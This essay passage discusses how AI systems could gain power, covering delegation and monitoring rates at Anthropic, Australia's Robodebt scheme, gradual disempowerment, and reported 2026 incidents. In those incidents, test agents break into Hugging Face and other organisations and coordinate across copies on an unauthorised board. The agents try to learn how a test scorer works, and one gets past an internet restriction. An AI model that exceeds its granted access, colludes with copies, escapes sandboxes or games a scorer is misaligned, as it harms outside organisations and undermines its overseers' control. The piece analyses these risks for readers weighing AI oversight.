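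Delegating work does not hand over power as long as the person delegating still chooses the goal and can stop the work. At Anthropic, people apparently still make many of the decisions. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a company study in which agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something. But by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn.

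Waiting for human approval costs money, so a company has a reason to let agents ask for it less often. It also has to delegate some of the supervision to software. Anthropic's agents made more than 1 billion decisions in August, and its monitors passed about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, or about one for every 4.5 million decisions. People look at much more than this because employees also see the work of the agents they direct, but software determines which of the problems those employees miss will reach a human.

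Information about other companies is thinner. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, was automation, meaning that the customer handed over a task instead of working on it with the model. On Claude.ai, the chat website, the figure was about half. A later Anthropic report found that by November people on the website were again working with Claude more often than handing tasks over. These figures come from early adopters and do not measure how much authority goes with each task, so translating a manual and refusing a loan could each count as one automated task.

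Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows more clearly what happens when people hand over authority. From 2016 the government let a computer program decide, with very little human checking, which welfare recipients owed money. The program averaged a person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six would therefore appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight while claiming. The scheme raised invalid debts of about A$1.7 billion against more than 400,000 people, many of whom paid. In November 2019 the government conceded in a court case that it could not lawfully base a debt on this averaging, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

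The program was far less intelligent than the people it sent bills to, and it had power over them only because the letters came from a government that could take money from their tax refunds. A machine can therefore be given power without being clever, if it is cheap and officials want what it produces. The government could end the practice whenever it chose, which is somewhat reassuring. But it took about three years to do so, even though welfare recipients, lawyers and some of its own staff had objected early on.

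### Access that nobody granted

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The largest involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face's systems were attacked on 11–13 July, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that the attacker was probably a swarm of its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking skill.

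METR reported on 26 August, after its own investigation, that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also paused some of its training.

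Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest test took place in April. One model released malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to the news agency Anadolu. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The same month, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a wider pause.

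These incidents are good evidence for Wyeth's account of intelligence. Nobody had authorised the agents to enter these systems, and nobody at Hugging Face had to trust them or recognise their authority. Power therefore does not always depend on someone's consent, at least when it is power over computers. The July attack also fits Karnofsky's warning about copies that act together. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it, which OpenAI discovered a week after the attack had ended.

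However, the agents gained access, which is far from lasting power. An intruder's access ends when the owner shuts it out or somebody switches the intruder off, and OpenAI could switch these agents off because they ran under its control. The motive METR describes was also narrow. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how a test is scored has greatly escalated its privileges for a small goal, but it has no evident plan for keeping what it gets. LeCun blames the incidents on leaky sandboxes, and that explains much of what happened in Anthropic's badly configured tests.

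Human thieves have the same difficulty in keeping what they take. In February 2016 hackers sent orders to move almost $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines and then casinos there, and the central bank never recovered most of it. The hackers could keep that money because people outside the bank had opened accounts to receive it. An AI system would also need accomplices, or computers outside its owner's control, and either might be easier to get than an army.

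We also cannot estimate from the published cases how often AI systems break into other systems. Companies can disclose only the break-ins that somebody noticed, so AI systems that hide well would appear less often in the record. But the companies were deliberately testing hacking, often without the safeguards that customers encounter, so agents doing ordinary office work probably break into other systems far less often.

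### Losing control by degrees

AI systems can gain power without breaking into anything if people keep giving them more to do. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control in this way, without a hostile AI or a single dramatic advance. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because these institutions depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions can keep running while responding less to what people want.

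A government funded mainly by taxes on automated companies, for example, would have less reason to keep its citizens content, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. When people lose influence in one area, they also become more likely to lose it in others. Companies with few human employees could spend their profits on political influence and media, weakening the laws and habits that would have protected people's remaining influence.

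Sceptics say that a machine would stay weak because people must recognise its authority. Kulveit and colleagues describe people granting that authority one decision at a time, because each decision is cheaper or better when a machine makes it. Clever humans' lack of power is not evidence against this, because few employers have ever had the chance to replace their whole staff with thousands of copies of their best worker.

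Patel describes a milder version of the same process, in which automated firms outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. Suppose that automated firms produce 1 per cent of an economy's output and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. After 30 years they would produce half of all output, and after 40 years more than four-fifths, without anybody having seized anything in any particular year. The growth rates are only an illustration, and real firms would run out of customers or raw materials if they grew so fast for so long.

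At first, the winners in Patel's picture would be the people who own the automated firms. That could be an alarming concentration of power, but humans would still hold it. Keeping it would depend on the owners' ability to judge what their systems were doing and replace them. The Frankish kings of the seventh century left much of the running of their kingdom to an official called the mayor of the palace. The mayors built up land and followers of their own, and in 751 one of them, Pepin, deposed the king and took the throne. Grace's point about property matters here because AI systems cannot own land. If the law continues to deny them property, it will be harder for them to take power as Pepin did.

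*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of the process in three steps: capable AI comes into wide use, it displaces people from paid work, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. The last step is the weakest, since a rich automated economy could support everybody through taxes and public payments. But people without work could not bargain by withholding their labor, so they would depend on the goodwill of whoever made the payments. They would have to secure the payments while they still had some bargaining power.

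*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for a different reason. They make the large assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Data centres need power stations, imported chips and a reasonably peaceful country, and a society in which most people were losing their livelihoods might not provide these for long. Angry voters could elect a government that restricted AI, or a war could cut off the supply of chips. Even the incidents of 2026 led OpenAI to interrupt its training, though this was the company's choice and the public did not impose it.

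Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people have to resist while resistance still works, and that a slow loss of power gives them few obvious occasions to start. The Robodebt scheme harmed identifiable people in a way a court could recognise, whereas a bank that lets software make slightly more of its lending decisions each year harms nobody in particular. But a slow process, unlike a sudden takeover, leaves years to notice the trend and pass laws, and much of the disagreement is about whether people would use that time.

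To use it, they would need to know how far the process had gone. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures for AI research, such as the share of spending that goes to capital, which would rise as companies spent more on computers relative to staff. They also want to know whether human oversight keeps up with the pace of the research. A company could run a cruder check by switching off its agents for a day and seeing which jobs its staff could still do. If that test would be too disruptive to run, the company's legal right to switch the agents off would give it little real control.
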